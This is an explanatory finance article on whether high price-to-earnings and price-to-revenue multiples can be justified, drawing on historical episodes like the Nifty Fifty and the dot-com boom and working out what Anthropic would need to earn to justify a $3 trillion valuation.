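The typical Shiller ratio has risen over time. Its median is about 17 over the whole record, about 20 over the past 50 years and about 27 since 2000. If the economy has changed in ways that make a dollar of earnings worth more, Graham's ceiling may be out of date.

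Growth is the most obvious justification. If a company's earnings rise by 25 per cent a year for three years and its share price does not change, a share bought at 30 times earnings will trade at about 15 times the new earnings. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School and a long-standing optimist about shares, made this argument for Nvidia in March 2026. Nvidia was then trading at a multiple in the low 20s while growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, and *Siegel* (Temple, 2026) quotes him calling that "an awful lot of discounting". Two more years of 35 per cent earnings growth would cut a multiple of 22 to 12 at an unchanged price.

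The S&P 500's earnings in the second quarter of 2026 were 52 per cent higher than a year before, compared with a ten-year average growth rate of 11.2 per cent. Alphabet and Amazon account for much of that growth, but earnings in the rest of the index still rose by 33.8 per cent.

Companies in the index also kept 17.0 per cent of sales as profit in the second quarter, the highest net margin since FactSet began tracking it in 2009 and above the five-year average of 12.4 per cent. Without Alphabet and Amazon, the margin was 15.1 per cent, which would still have been a record. Higher margins raise earnings, so the price can rise in proportion without a higher multiple. They help justify a higher multiple if they show that companies face less competition than before and can expect high returns on new investment.

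Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, observe that American share valuations have been above historical norms for 25 to 30 years. They argue that workers' falling share of corporate output, together with relatively weak investment, has persistently lowered earnings relative to company valuations, even with no change in expected returns or growth. In the formula above, lower investment can justify a higher multiple because a company that needs less reinvestment for the same growth can pay out more of its earnings. With growth of 5.4 per cent, Larch would justify a multiple of only 21 if its return on equity were 12 per cent instead of 25, and 34 if it were 50 per cent. This argument suits a small software company much better than it suits Anthropic, which spends heavily on computing power.

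Interest rates matter too, because investors who can get little from bonds will accept less from shares. At the peak of the dot-com boom in early 2000, ten-year US government bonds had a real yield of nearly 4 per cent, well above the Shiller earnings yield on shares. In April 2026 shares had the higher yield. The Shiller ratio was 38.7, an earnings yield of 2.6 per cent, which GuruFocus put at 1.49 percentage points above the real yield on bonds. Shares were therefore nearly as expensive as in 2000 by the Shiller ratio, but considerably less expensive relative to bonds.

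### How a multiple of 30 can go wrong

Profit margins can fall. Suppose a company's shares trade at 30 times earnings and its margin is 15.1 per cent, the same as that of the S&P 500 without Alphabet and Amazon. If the margin returned to the five-year average of 12.4 per cent, profit on the same sales would drop by 18 per cent, and the same share price would be more than 36 times earnings.

Some of the growth in 2026 was also temporary. Energy companies' earnings rose by 146 per cent in the second quarter, the most of any sector, because the average oil price was 45 per cent higher than a year earlier. Such profits make a trailing multiple misleadingly low. Analysts expected the whole index's earnings growth to slow from 31.2 per cent in 2026 to 14.4 per cent in 2027, still above its ten-year average.

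Interest rates can rise again, and shares with high multiples lose the most value when they do, because more of that value comes from profits many years away. In the Larch example, an increase in the required return from 8 to 9 per cent cuts the value of the share at 30 times earnings by 28 per cent, but that of the share at 15 times by only 14 per cent.

High multiples are also less connected to later growth than the name "growth stock" suggests. In a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, researchers concluded that future earnings growth mattered less to a share's multiple than either mispricing or investors' willingness to pay extra for shares that protect them against particular risks. Their results fitted mispricing better. Myers, one of the researchers, said that if companies with high multiples "do not grow faster than their peers, calling them growth firms is a misnomer".

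Research Affiliates found something similar among the largest American companies. Over 35 years, operating cash flow grew by about 6.5 per cent a year at the 500 largest companies and about 9 per cent at those just below them in size. The smaller companies' shares returned only 0.6 percentage points a year more, because investors paid increasingly high multiples for the largest companies. By mid-2025 the top 500 cost 80 per cent more, relative to cash flow, than the next 500. Research Affiliates designs investment strategies that favour cheaper shares, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a rising multiple can lift returns only while it keeps rising.

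Sentiment can change quickly, as it did in the autumn of 2026. In early November, after the Democrats won control of Congress, investors began to worry about a political backlash against data centres. Yardeni's *US MARKETS CALL* (2026) described valuations falling while earnings soared, with the losses concentrated in shares linked to AI. An equally weighted version of the S&P 500 stayed near its record, but by 25 November the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 19.5 per cent from its peak, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026). A buyer can lose money this way even when profits are good. If a company's earnings rise by 25 per cent but its multiple falls from 30 to 22, its shares lose about 8 per cent.

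### What followed high multiples in the past

If investors are right to pay high multiples for the whole market, earnings should grow faster than usual afterwards. Campbell and Shiller, in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, tested this with American data from 1871 to 2000 and data for twelve countries since 1970. They found that valuation ratios were poor at forecasting growth in earnings, dividends or productivity, and were mainly useful for forecasting share prices. High ratios tended to return to normal because prices did badly, and seldom because profits caught up.

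CXO Advisory's *Is Irrational Exuberance Over Yet?* quotes Campbell and Shiller's forecast from the market's level in 2000, which amounts to a fall of about 45 per cent in share prices after inflation. Over the following ten years, the S&P 500 lost more than a third of its real value, excluding dividends.

Later work supports the link over long periods but not short ones. Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) compares the Shiller ratio with returns on American shares from 1881 to October 2017. The relationship over one year is hard to see without a line drawn through the data, but it is much stronger over ten and twenty years. The long-term evidence is limited, because 136 years contain only 13 separate decades and six separate twenty-year periods, so most of the periods plotted on such a chart overlap.

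Forecasters who expected the ratio to fall have also been wrong over the past decade. The San Francisco Fed's *Stock Market Valuation and the Macroeconomy* (2017) found that a few economic variables could explain most of the ratio's rise since 2009, and its model predicted a modest decline over the next ten years. The ratio rose instead, and by August 2026 the S&P 500 had nearly tripled.

The Shiller ratio may be biased. Siegel (2016) argued in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* that changes in accounting rules had distorted the earnings used to calculate it, for instance by making companies record changes in the market value of some assets. When he used a more consistent measure of corporate profits from the national accounts, the ratio forecast returns better and the outlook for shares improved significantly. The objection is reasonable, but in 2026 the same kind of accounting was adding very large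 gains to earnings, which lowered the Shiller ratio.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a buyer of the whole American market at a Shiller ratio of 41 should expect lower returns than usual over the next decade. In April, GuruFocus's model implied a return of 2.1 per cent a year. But such forecasts are very uncertain, and they apply to the market, not to individual companies. A single company bought at 30 times earnings can do far better if it grows faster than buyers expected.

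### The Nifty Fifty

The best-known test of that possibility is the Nifty Fifty, a group of large American companies that were very popular with investors in the early 1970s, including Coca-Cola, Xerox, Polaroid and McDonald's. People called them "one-decision" shares because investors only had to decide to buy them and would never need to sell. MoneyWeek's *The 'nifty fifty'* puts their average price in 1972 at 41.9 times earnings, against 18.9 times for the S&P 500.

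Investors had good reasons for their enthusiasm. Berkin and Lakshmanan, of the fund manager Bridgeway, examined 76 shares from two lists of the Nifty Fifty that circulated at the time. These companies' earnings had grown by more than 22 per cent a year over the five years to 1972, compared with 4 per cent for the S&P 500. A recession followed. The 76 shares fell by 19 per cent in 1973 and 38 per cent in 1974. From 1973 to 1977 they lost 4.4 per cent a year, while the S&P 500 gained about 2.5 per cent. Their earnings still tended to grow faster than the market's, but not by enough to justify the prices buyers had paid.

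In 1998, Siegel asked whether the prices of 1972 had been wrong or investors had merely panicked in the crash. He followed 50 of the shares from December 1972 to August 1998 and found that they had returned about as much as the S&P 500, according to Real Investment Advice's *Are The Magnificent Seven In A Bubble?*. Their earnings had grown about 3 percentage points a year faster than the market's, enough to make up for the high starting price.

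Siegel also calculated a "warranted" multiple for each company, meaning the multiple that would have been fair in 1972 given its later growth. The tobacco company Philip Morris traded at 24 times earnings. Its earnings then grew by 17.9 per cent a year, against 8 per cent for the market, so its warranted multiple was 68.5. The shares would have been a bargain at 30 or even 50 times earnings. Siegel concluded in Wharton Magazine that a price of 30 times earnings or higher is no reason to avoid a large growth company.

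Returns differed widely within the group, however. Siegel split the shares into halves by their starting multiples, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. The cheaper 25 returned 14 per cent a year, against 12.7 per cent for the S&P 500. Over almost 26 years, that turns $1,000 into about $29,000 instead of $21,600. None of the shares that started above 57 times earnings matched the market. Forbes magazine had written after the crash that probably no sizeable company could be worth more than 50 times normal earnings. Forbes was nearly right about the most expensive shares, although MoneyWeek considers Siegel's study a refutation of its claim.

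The main criticism is about which shares belong in the test. There was never an official list, and Siegel used one from the bank Morgan Guaranty. According to Berkin and Lakshmanan, Fesenmaier and Smith pointed out in 2002 that many shares on it had fairly moderate multiples. They added a second list, from the broker Kidder Peabody, and followed the shares for 29 years. The shares on each list lagged the S&P 500 somewhat, and the 24 on both lists, probably investors' favorites, lagged by more. As in Siegel's data, the shares with the highest multiples had the lowest returns.

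The two studies differ on whether the group as a whole kept pace with the market or fell slightly behind, but both find that the danger was greatest for the shares with the highest multiples. A multiple of 30 was well below the group's average in 1972. Siegel has since become more cautious about high multiples in general. Crossing Wall Street's *The Future for Investors Is Bright* reports his later finding that shares with low multiples consistently did better, and quotes a warning against buyers who think that "growth will bail me out".

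Later favourites have had mixed results. Of the large technology and telecommunications companies that led the market in 1999, only Microsoft has meaningfully beaten it since, according to Morningstar's *The magnificent seven*. The FANG companies, which include Amazon and Google, increased their combined earnings elevenfold in little more than a decade, so their starting share prices hardly mattered. Berkin and Lakshmanan warned in 2021 that a similar group of six companies had ended 2020 at more than 48 times earnings. Alphabet, one of the six, was then worth about $1.2 trillion. By August 2026 it was worth $4.55 trillion, while the S&P 500 had roughly doubled.

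### Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stake

All these comparisons assume that earnings measure what a business makes from its customers. But most of Amazon's $62.6 billion of earnings in the second quarter of 2026 came from investment gains. These gains were $53.4 billion before tax and came mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Amazon raised the value of that stake in its accounts after the May funding round more than doubled Anthropic's valuation. The gains were largely on paper, because Amazon had not sold the investment for cash.

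Amazon reported earnings of $5.75 a share, while analysts had expected $1.82. Without the gain on its investments, net income would have been about $20 billion, or $1.88 a share, assuming the gain was taxed at the US federal rate of 21 per cent. Nearly all of the surprise therefore came from the investments.

One such quarter can greatly change a trailing multiple. If a company earns $1.82 a share in each of four quarters, or $7.28 in a year, and its shares cost $218, it trades at about 30 times earnings. If it instead earns $5.75 in one of those quarters, the year's earnings rise to $11.21 a share and the multiple falls to about 19.4. The shares then look about a third cheaper, even though the company has not sold any more to its customers.

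Alphabet, another of Anthropic's backers, reported a $98 billion gain in the same quarter, mostly from unrealised gains on shares it owned. Together, Amazon and Alphabet accounted for about 67 per cent of the dollar increase in the S&P 500's second-quarter earnings between the end of June and 28 August. The index's trailing multiple of 26.4 therefore looked lower than its companies' ordinary business would justify. The forward multiple is a better guide because analysts don't usually forecast gains of this kind.

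Comparing individual companies needs similar care because many American companies publish adjusted earnings, which leave out items they consider exceptional, alongside their official earnings. Butters explains that FactSet used official earnings for Amazon and Alphabet but adjusted earnings for Nvidia, because most analysts did the same. Nvidia's adjusted earnings of $2.22 a share excluded its investment gains, while its official earnings were $2.46. Comparing Nvidia's multiple with Amazon's without correcting for this difference makes Amazon look cheaper than it is.

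Amazon's price-to-earnings multiple also depends partly on Anthropic's valuation. When investors pay more for Anthropic, Amazon's reported earnings rise, and its own shares look cheaper relative to those earnings. If Anthropic's valuation fell far enough, Amazon would have to record a loss on its stake, and its multiple would rise even if its shops and data centres were doing as well as before.

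## What is lost when a company is priced on revenue instead of profit?

A revenue multiple ignores every cost of running the business, so two companies can have the same multiple even if one keeps a third of its sales as profit and the other keeps nothing. But investors can still use it when a company makes a loss and has no meaningful price-to-earnings multiple. Revenue also excludes investment gains, so Amazon's stake in Anthropic can distort Amazon's earnings but not its revenue.

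### Converting a revenue multiple into an earnings multiple

Net margin, the share of revenue that a company keeps as earnings, connects the two multiples:

earnings multiple = revenue multiple ÷ net margin

Larch, the invented booking-software company, trades at 3 times revenue and has a net margin of 10 per cent. Dividing 3 by 0.10 gives 30 times earnings. At the investor's 30 times revenue, the results are far higher:

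| Net margin | Earnings multiple at 30 times revenue | Earnings yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 17% (S&P 500's record, second quarter of 2026) | 176 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 150 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 40% | 75 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 30 | 3.3% |

Anthropic expected an operating profit of about 5 per cent of revenue for its second quarter. At that margin, a valuation of 30 times revenue is nearly 600 times profit, even before interest and tax are deducted.

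Dividing a company's price-to-sales ratio by its price-to-earnings ratio gives its net margin. The Economist's *Is Palantir the next big short?* put Palantir at around 120 times sales and more than 600 times its past year's earnings, which implies a net margin of just under 20 per cent. Palantir was then worth $430 billion. In August 2026 it was again worth roughly that much, at 53 times the year's expected revenue. Sales had grown greatly in between, but the fall in the multiple had cancelled out the benefit to shareholders.

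### The margin a buyer has to assume

Investors have good reason to look past a young company's profits, because spending on growth reduces them. Suppose $3 million of Larch's $9 million of costs pays for salespeople and advertising to win new dentists. Without that spending, and ignoring the extra tax, Larch would earn $4 million instead of $1 million, and its $30 million market value would be 7.5 times earnings. A buyer who looks only at today's earnings treats Larch as a poor business when it may be investing in new customers.

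But Larch would stop growing if it stopped that spending. A buyer can't count on both the 40 per cent margin and the growth in the same year, and has to guess when the company can spend less without falling behind its rivals.

Wang reported that Anthropic's investors were betting that margins would widen as training and running its models became more efficient. Anyone who pays a multiple of revenue is implicitly forecasting margins too. If a share costs 30 times revenue and sales quadruple while the share price stays the same, the multiple falls to 7.5. With a net margin of 30 per cent, the share would then cost 25 times earnings, about the average for the Nasdaq 100 on forecast earnings in August. With a margin of 10 per cent, it would cost 75 times earnings, which is far too much even though the buyer forecast growth correctly.

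### Costs that a revenue figure leaves out

Serving one more dentist costs Larch almost nothing, because the software already exists. An AI company uses computing power for every answer its model gives, so its costs rise with its sales. If Larch spends $10 of each $100 of sales on servers, its gross margin is 90 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. An AI company that spends $50 of each $100 of sales on computing has a gross margin of 50 per cent, and it still has to pay its researchers and train its next model.

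The yearly cost of training depends on how long a model sells. Say a company spends $4 million on a model that brings in $10 million a year. If customers keep buying it for four years, training takes 10 per cent of revenue. If a rival releases something better after a year and the company has to train a replacement, training takes 40 per cent. When a company needs a new model every year to keep its customers, training is a running cost like rent, even if the company presents it as an investment.

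Anthropic includes the cloud providers' cut of sales in its revenue and OpenAI leaves it out, a difference that affects valuations based on revenue but not those based on profit. Suppose a cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 yearly sale and the AI company makes a profit of $16 on it. At 30 times revenue, the sale adds $3,000 to the company's value under Anthropic's method and $2,400 under OpenAI's. At 30 times profit, it adds $480 under either method.

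A revenue figure also doesn't show whether customers stay. Suppose two companies each have $10 million of yearly revenue and want to grow by 20 per cent, to $12 million. One loses 5 per cent of its existing revenue a year and needs $2.5 million of new business. The other loses 30 per cent and needs $5 million. If winning a dollar of yearly revenue costs a dollar in sales and marketing, the second company has to spend $2.5 million more than the first, a quarter of its current revenue, to report the same growth. David Merkel, a principal at Aleph Investments, raised a related doubt with Wang, asking whether AI really adds so much to productivity. Customers who decide that it doesn't will eventually cut their spending.

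### Equal sales, unequal value

Rowan and Hazel, two more invented companies, each have revenue of $10 million, growing by 15 per cent a year. Rowan's net margin is 30 per cent and Hazel's is 6 per cent. A banker who applies a revenue multiple of 5 values both at $50 million.

After five years, each company has revenue of $20.1 million, on which Rowan earns $6 million and Hazel $1.2 million. At 20 times earnings, Rowan is then worth about $121 million and Hazel $24 million. To an investor who requires a return of 8 per cent a year, those sums are worth $82 million and $16 million today, ignoring profits earned in the meantime. The banker's price is therefore a bargain for Rowan but three times what Hazel is worth. Hazel would have to triple its margin to about 18 per cent to justify that price, and its sales growth is not evidence that it can.

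Hazel's profit is also much more fragile. If computing costs rise by 3 per cent of revenue at both companies, Rowan loses a tenth of its profit and Hazel loses half.

### Scott McNealy on ten times revenue

Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, was a favourite share of the dot-com boom. Its market value reached about $200 billion, or 10 times revenue. Sound Mind Investing's *What were you thinking* reproduces what Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, told BusinessWeek in March 2002, after the crash. To pay investors back in ten years at that price, McNealy said, Sun would have to give them all of its revenue as dividends. It would have to build its computers at no cost, pay its 39,000 employees nothing and owe no tax. Shareholders would also have to pay no tax on their dividends, which McNealy called "kind of illegal", and sales would have to hold up for a decade with no spending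 on research.

McNealy then asked whether anyone wanted to buy the stock at $64, its price at the peak. The Felder Report shows it rising from around $5 in 1996 to $64, then falling back to $5, a loss of 92 per cent. The high price was only one cause of the fall. BusinessWeek's *Sun A CEO's Last Stand* reports that almost all of McNealy's senior managers pleaded with him to scale back after the slump began in late 2000, but he refused because he expected the economy to recover quickly.

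His test is harsh because it assumes no growth. At 30 times revenue and a net margin of 20 per cent, a company that pays out all its profits would need 150 years to return the purchase price if its sales stayed flat. To return it in ten years, the company would have to increase sales by about 48 per cent a year without reinvesting any of its earnings.

In May 2026 Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, quoted McNealy to argue that AI shares were in a bigger bubble than that of 1999. Business Today's *This is an insane bubble* (2026) includes a reply from a social media user named Naren, who pointed out that Sun sold hardware at a margin of about 10 per cent, whereas Nvidia traded at 20 times sales with a margin of 63 per cent. On those figures, Nvidia was twice as expensive as Sun relative to revenue but about a third as expensive relative to earnings, at 32 times earnings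 against Sun's 100. Naren was right that a revenue multiple means little without a margin, but this defence only helps companies that already have high margins.

### The internet shares of 1999

In October 1999, the 199 internet companies that Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley was tracking had a combined market value of $450 billion, on sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*). That is about 21 times revenue, lower than the multiple the investor proposed for Anthropic. For that price to equal 30 times earnings, the companies would have had to keep 71 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, but they were losing about 30 cents.

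New issues were even more expensive. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has collected figures on American IPOs since 1980. The table uses the technology listings from his *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), with multiples based on the closing price on the first day of trading.

| Year | Median multiple of past year's sales | Share of companies with a profit | Median yearly sales |
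|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.8 | 71% | $21 million |
| 1997 | 5.7 | 50% | $21 million |
| 1999 | 43.0 | 14% | $12 million |
| 2000 | 49.5 | 14% | $12 million |
| 2012 | 5.0 | 43% | $113 million |
| 2021 | 17.8 | 22% | $208 million |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 24% | $93 million |

Since the dot-com years, technology companies have listed with much larger sales and at lower multiples, but most still make a loss. Across all industries, loss-making companies rose from 19 per cent of IPOs in the 1980s to 61 per cent from 2001 to 2025.

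Not all buyers in 1999 were naive about this. WilmerHale's *Internet IPOs Conclude a Sensational Year in 1999* compared the valuations to a venture capitalist's approach of accepting many certain losers in the hope of a few big winners. That can work for someone who owns the whole portfolio at sensible prices, but it is much less reassuring for someone who owns shares in only one company.

### Later returns on shares with high revenue multiples

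Alpha Architect's *Buying stocks trading above 10x sales a good idea* tested the 1,500 largest American shares, excluding property trusts, from January 1990 to March 2019. Each month it sorted them by whether they traded above or below 10 times revenue, and on average about 70 were above. This expensive group did worse than the market over the full period and at its worst lost 81 per cent from peak to trough, but it beat the market over the last ten years of the test. The monthly sorting helps the group's results somewhat, because it favours shares whose prices are already rising and drops those that fall below the line.

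Schwartz and Attia (2023), in *The long-term winning high multiple stocks*, followed 99 companies that had at some point traded at the highest revenue multiple among large American stocks. Over the next five years, their shares lost an average of 2 per cent a year, while the market gained 10 per cent a year. At those rates, $1,000 becomes about $900 instead of $1,600.

Most of these companies were growing fast, which makes the result more troubling for anyone who uses growth to justify a price. The ones that beat the market over ten years typically increased their sales by 33.2 per cent a year, against 5.2 per cent for the market. Shareholders lost money in the ones that fell behind, even though those companies typically increased their sales by 23.2 per cent a year, enough to multiply sales eightfold in a decade.

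Kailash Concepts' *Market cap vs revenue implications of 20x price to sales ratio* examined shares priced above 20 times sales, closer to the multiple proposed for Anthropic. These shares had a 31 per cent chance of beating the S&P 500 over one year and a 23 per cent chance over three. Within ten years, 55 per cent had left the stock exchange. Kailash sells research and has a sister company that favours cheap shares, and it doesn't say which years its sample covers. Some of the departures may have been takeovers at a good price, so the odds over one to three years are more useful evidence.

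Shares that are expensive by either measure tend to disappoint, but James O'Shaughnessy's study of American shares from 1951 to 2003, summarised in Stockopedia's *Price to sales the king of value factors*, suggests that those with high revenue multiples do worse than those with high earnings multiples. The tenth of shares with the highest earnings multiples returned 9 per cent a year, while the tenth with the highest revenue multiples returned only 3 per cent, less than inflation. Over 52 years, $1,000 grows to about $88,000 at the first rate and $4,700 at the second. *The relative performance of the PSR and PER investment strategies*, a study of 1976 to 1984, found that a low revenue multiple helped identify good investments, even among companies losing money, but that a low earnings multiple separated winners from losers better.

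In October 2025, investors were still paying more than 10 times sales for roughly 8 per cent of all American shares, close to the peak reached in 2000, according to GMO (2025), a fund manager known for warning about bubbles.

### Loss-making companies after their IPOs

Large companies without profits look better in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025). It follows 9,181 companies that listed between 1980 and 2023, from the close of their first day of trading for up to three years. Sales figures are in 2024 dollars.

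| Company at its IPO | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales under $100 million, loss | 2,863 | −10.2% | −40.5 points |
| Sales under $100 million, profit | 2,305 | 25.7% | −25.3 points |
| Sales over $100 million, loss | 1,011 | 26.6% | −2.3 points |
| Sales over $100 million, profit | 3,002 | 40.3% | −3.0 points |

Small companies with losses did terribly. Above $100 million of sales, both profitable and loss-making companies came close to matching the market. Asked in Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* what distinguishes the leaders from the laggards, Ritter answered "Sales". Excluding the listings of 1999 and 2000, large technology companies with losses beat the market by 11.1 percentage points over three years, while profitable ones beat it by 15.6 points.

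This evidence supports buying a company such as Anthropic before it has steady profits, but it is little help in judging the price. Ritter sorts companies by size and profit, not by their revenue multiples. The evidence also leaves out 1999 and 2000, when buyers paid the highest multiples on record.

### Amazon, and the companies that did not survive

Defenders of pricing companies on revenue usually cite Amazon, which listed in 1997 at 27.8 times revenue. In 1999 investors were already marking it down for its widening losses. Its shares peaked that December and had fallen by more than 90 per cent by the autumn of 2001. An investor who bought at the peak and held on had to wait until 2009 to break even, but by the end of 2025 the shares were worth roughly forty times the purchase price.

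Amazon shows that a company can be worth far more than its early profits suggest, and that a crash in its shares doesn't always mean the business has failed. It doesn't show that a buyer in 1999 could have expected such a result. People cite Amazon because it survived, and rarely mention the internet companies that closed. Suppose someone had put $1,000 into each of 20 internet companies at the peak, and one had risen fortyfold while the other 19 became worthless. The $20,000 would have become $40,000 after 26 years, a return of 2.7 per cent a year.

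One winner in 20 is close to what some professionals expected. Morgan Stanley's internet analysts defended their record on a site run by Astraea, writing that they had always told clients that 5 per cent of technology companies would create more than 80 per cent of the wealth, and that 70 per cent of internet IPOs would end up below their issue price. They also acknowledged that they had not downgraded specific shares.

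Early buyers of web companies could profit without picking the winner. In November 2000, with the crash well under way, the 34 web companies that had listed in 1997 were together worth 330 per cent more than at their offering prices, according to CNN Money's *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (2000). Much of that gain probably came from the largest successes, including Amazon. But the typical technology company that listed in 1997 was priced at under 6 times sales, and buyers in 1999 paid more than seven times as much for each dollar of revenue.

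Nvidia is a more recent exception, and several forecasters misjudged it. In 2023, when it traded at 37 times revenue, Sound Mind Investing compared it to Sun Microsystems. Schwartz and Attia calculated that Nvidia would need sales of $197 billion by 2028 to grow like past winners, and thought this very unlikely. It reached $215 billion about two years early. Alex Sacerdote, the founder of the fund manager Whale Rock Capital, now says that his firm was "paying 4 times earnings" when it bought Nvidia in 2023 (Richmond 2026, *Prominent Tech Investor*). No company can trade at 37 times revenue and 4 times the same year's earnings, so Sacerdote must be dividing the 2023 price by profits that Nvidia made later. An investor can calculate that ratio only afterwards, and Nvidia's is low because its sales and margins both rose.

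The AI companies of 2026 have far more revenue than the dot-com companies had. Anthropic's run-rate at the end of July, $65 billion, was three times the combined sales of Meeker's 199 companies. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist at Backed VC, made this point to Nolan, contrasting AI companies with those that had listed on "user numbers" alone, though he also expects many AI start-ups now worth billions to "go to zero". Large sales are good evidence that customers want the product, and they make a complete collapse less likely, but they don't protect investors who have paid too much. At its peak Sun had about $20 billion in revenue, nearly as much as all 199 internet companies put together, and its shareholders still lost 92 per cent.

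## What would Anthropic have to earn to be worth $3 trillion?

At 30 times earnings, a company worth $3 trillion earns $100 billion a year. Gerut calculated in August that Anthropic would need yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be worth $2 trillion at the average multiples of the Nasdaq 100. To be worth $3 trillion at the same multiples, it would need profits of about $88 billion over the past year or $120 billion over the next.

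Few companies earn that much. In their last full financial years, Microsoft earned $133.7 billion, Alphabet $132 billion, Nvidia $120.1 billion and Apple $112 billion. Amazon fell short, with $77.7 billion. Anthropic's expected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter comes to about $2.2 billion over a year. That profit would have to grow roughly 45-fold to reach $100 billion, even before interest and tax.

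The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because nobody who pays $3 trillion expects $100 billion of profit this year. But buyers want a return for waiting, so by the time the profits arrive, the company has to be worth much more than $3 trillion.

### Working backwards from the price

Suppose investors require 10 per cent a year, and Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares. Their whole return then has to come from a rise in the company's value, and the revenue it needs follows from a short formula:

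revenue needed = price × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (exit multiple × net margin)

Here r is the required return, n is the number of years the buyer holds the shares, and the exit multiple is the price-to-earnings multiple after n years.

For a buyer at $3 trillion to earn 10 per cent a year, Anthropic has to be worth about $4.8 trillion after five years. If the shares trade at 25 times earnings, close to the Nasdaq 100's average on forecast earnings in August, the company has to earn $193 billion a year by then. At a net margin of 30 per cent, it needs annual revenue of about $640 billion. If the buyer holds for ten years, Anthropic needs a value of $7.8 trillion, annual earnings of $311 billion and annual revenue of $1.04 trillion, which is more than the $819 billion that Apple and Alphabet together took in during their last financial years.

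Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. From that level, revenue would have to grow by 57 per cent a year for five years, or by 31 per cent a year for ten. The five-year path reaches roughly $160 billion in 2028, and the company's forecast for that year is somewhat higher. If Anthropic meets the forecast, its revenue will then need to grow by about 46 per cent a year until 2031, or 23 per cent a year until 2036.

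Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Revenue in five years | Yearly growth | Revenue in ten years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $644 billion | 57% | $1.04 trillion | 31% |
| Net margin of 20% | $966 billion | 70% | $1.56 trillion | 37% |
| Net margin of 40% | $483 billion | 48% | $778 billion | 28% |
| Exit multiple of 15 | $1.07 trillion | 74% | $1.73 trillion | 38% |
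| Exit multiple of 35 | $460 billion | 47% | $741 billion | 27% |
| Required return of 12% | $705 billion | 60% | $1.24 trillion | 34% |
| 2% more shares every year | $711 billion | 60% | $1.26 trillion | 34% |

The required revenue changes much more when the margin and the multiple change together. Anthropic would need $556 billion of revenue in ten years with a margin of 40 per cent and a multiple of 35, but $2.6 trillion with a margin of 20 per cent and a multiple of 15.

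A net margin of 30 per cent is normal for the companies Anthropic would join. Gerut's figures put it at 27 per cent for Apple, 33 per cent for Alphabet and 56 per cent for Nvidia. It is a demanding assumption for Anthropic because computing takes more than half of its revenue, as Hawthorne (2026) shows in *Where Anthropic’s Revenue Goes, and Why It Matters*. If tax takes a quarter of profit, Anthropic needs a margin of 40 per cent before tax to keep 30 per cent after it. Even if computing took only half of revenue, 10 per cent would be left for salaries, sales, the cloud providers' cut and everything else. Anthropic therefore has to greatly reduce the share of revenue it spends on computing.

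When Anthropic issues new shares, each existing share represents less of the company. If the number of shares grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years, an original share represents 18 per cent less of the company. For its owner to earn 10 per cent a year, Anthropic has to be worth $9.5 trillion after ten years instead of $7.8 trillion. Shares sold to investors bring in cash that the company can use to grow, while shares given to employees replace part of their cash pay.

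Anthropic had already promised many shares it had not yet issued. In November, headlines about a single price range valued the company at anywhere from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the difference to the number of shares counted. Anyone quoting $3 trillion should say which count they are using.

Two analysts have estimated how much annual revenue Anthropic would need to justify a $2 trillion valuation. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calculated in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) that it would need close to $1.2 trillion in ten years, assuming an after-tax operating margin of 30 per cent and a cost of capital of 10 per cent. Chan Ahn, quoted by the trading platform Webull, put the figure at $725 billion by 2036. Scaled in proportion to a $3 trillion valuation, these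 estimates become about $1.8 trillion and $1.09 trillion.

Most of that gap comes from the exit multiple. Ahn assumes that investors in 2036 will pay 25 times free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs, tax and investment. Damodaran's numbers imply about 14 times after-tax profit. A buyer who relies on Ahn's multiple is therefore expecting to sell to someone still optimistic about growth, while Damodaran's multiple assumes that the company has matured.

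### What analysts made of the company

In June, PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, published a more detailed calculation of what would justify the $965 billion valuation of the May funding round. Rolfes (2026), in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, required a 12 per cent annual return and assumed that free cash flow would grow by 3 per cent a year indefinitely after 2030. A company is then worth about 11 times its yearly cash flow, since 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) is 11.1.

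Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, using a discount rate of 12 per cent a year to convert the 2030 value back to 2026. If 30 to 35 per cent of revenue became free cash flow, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. That cash-flow margin would require a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. Rolfes also valued Anthropic under better and worse scenarios.

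| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Path implied by the May price | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Even in the bull case, Anthropic is worth little more than half of $3 trillion. On Rolfes's assumptions, it would need revenue of roughly $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion by 2030 to justify $3 trillion, so its revenue would have to more than double every year for four years.

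That is too harsh, because a company that had doubled every year until 2030 is unlikely to drop to 3 per cent growth the next year, and investors would pay more than 11 times cash flow for it. But the margins in the base case look generous, because they leave only 10 to 15 per cent of revenue for staff, tax and all other non-computing costs.

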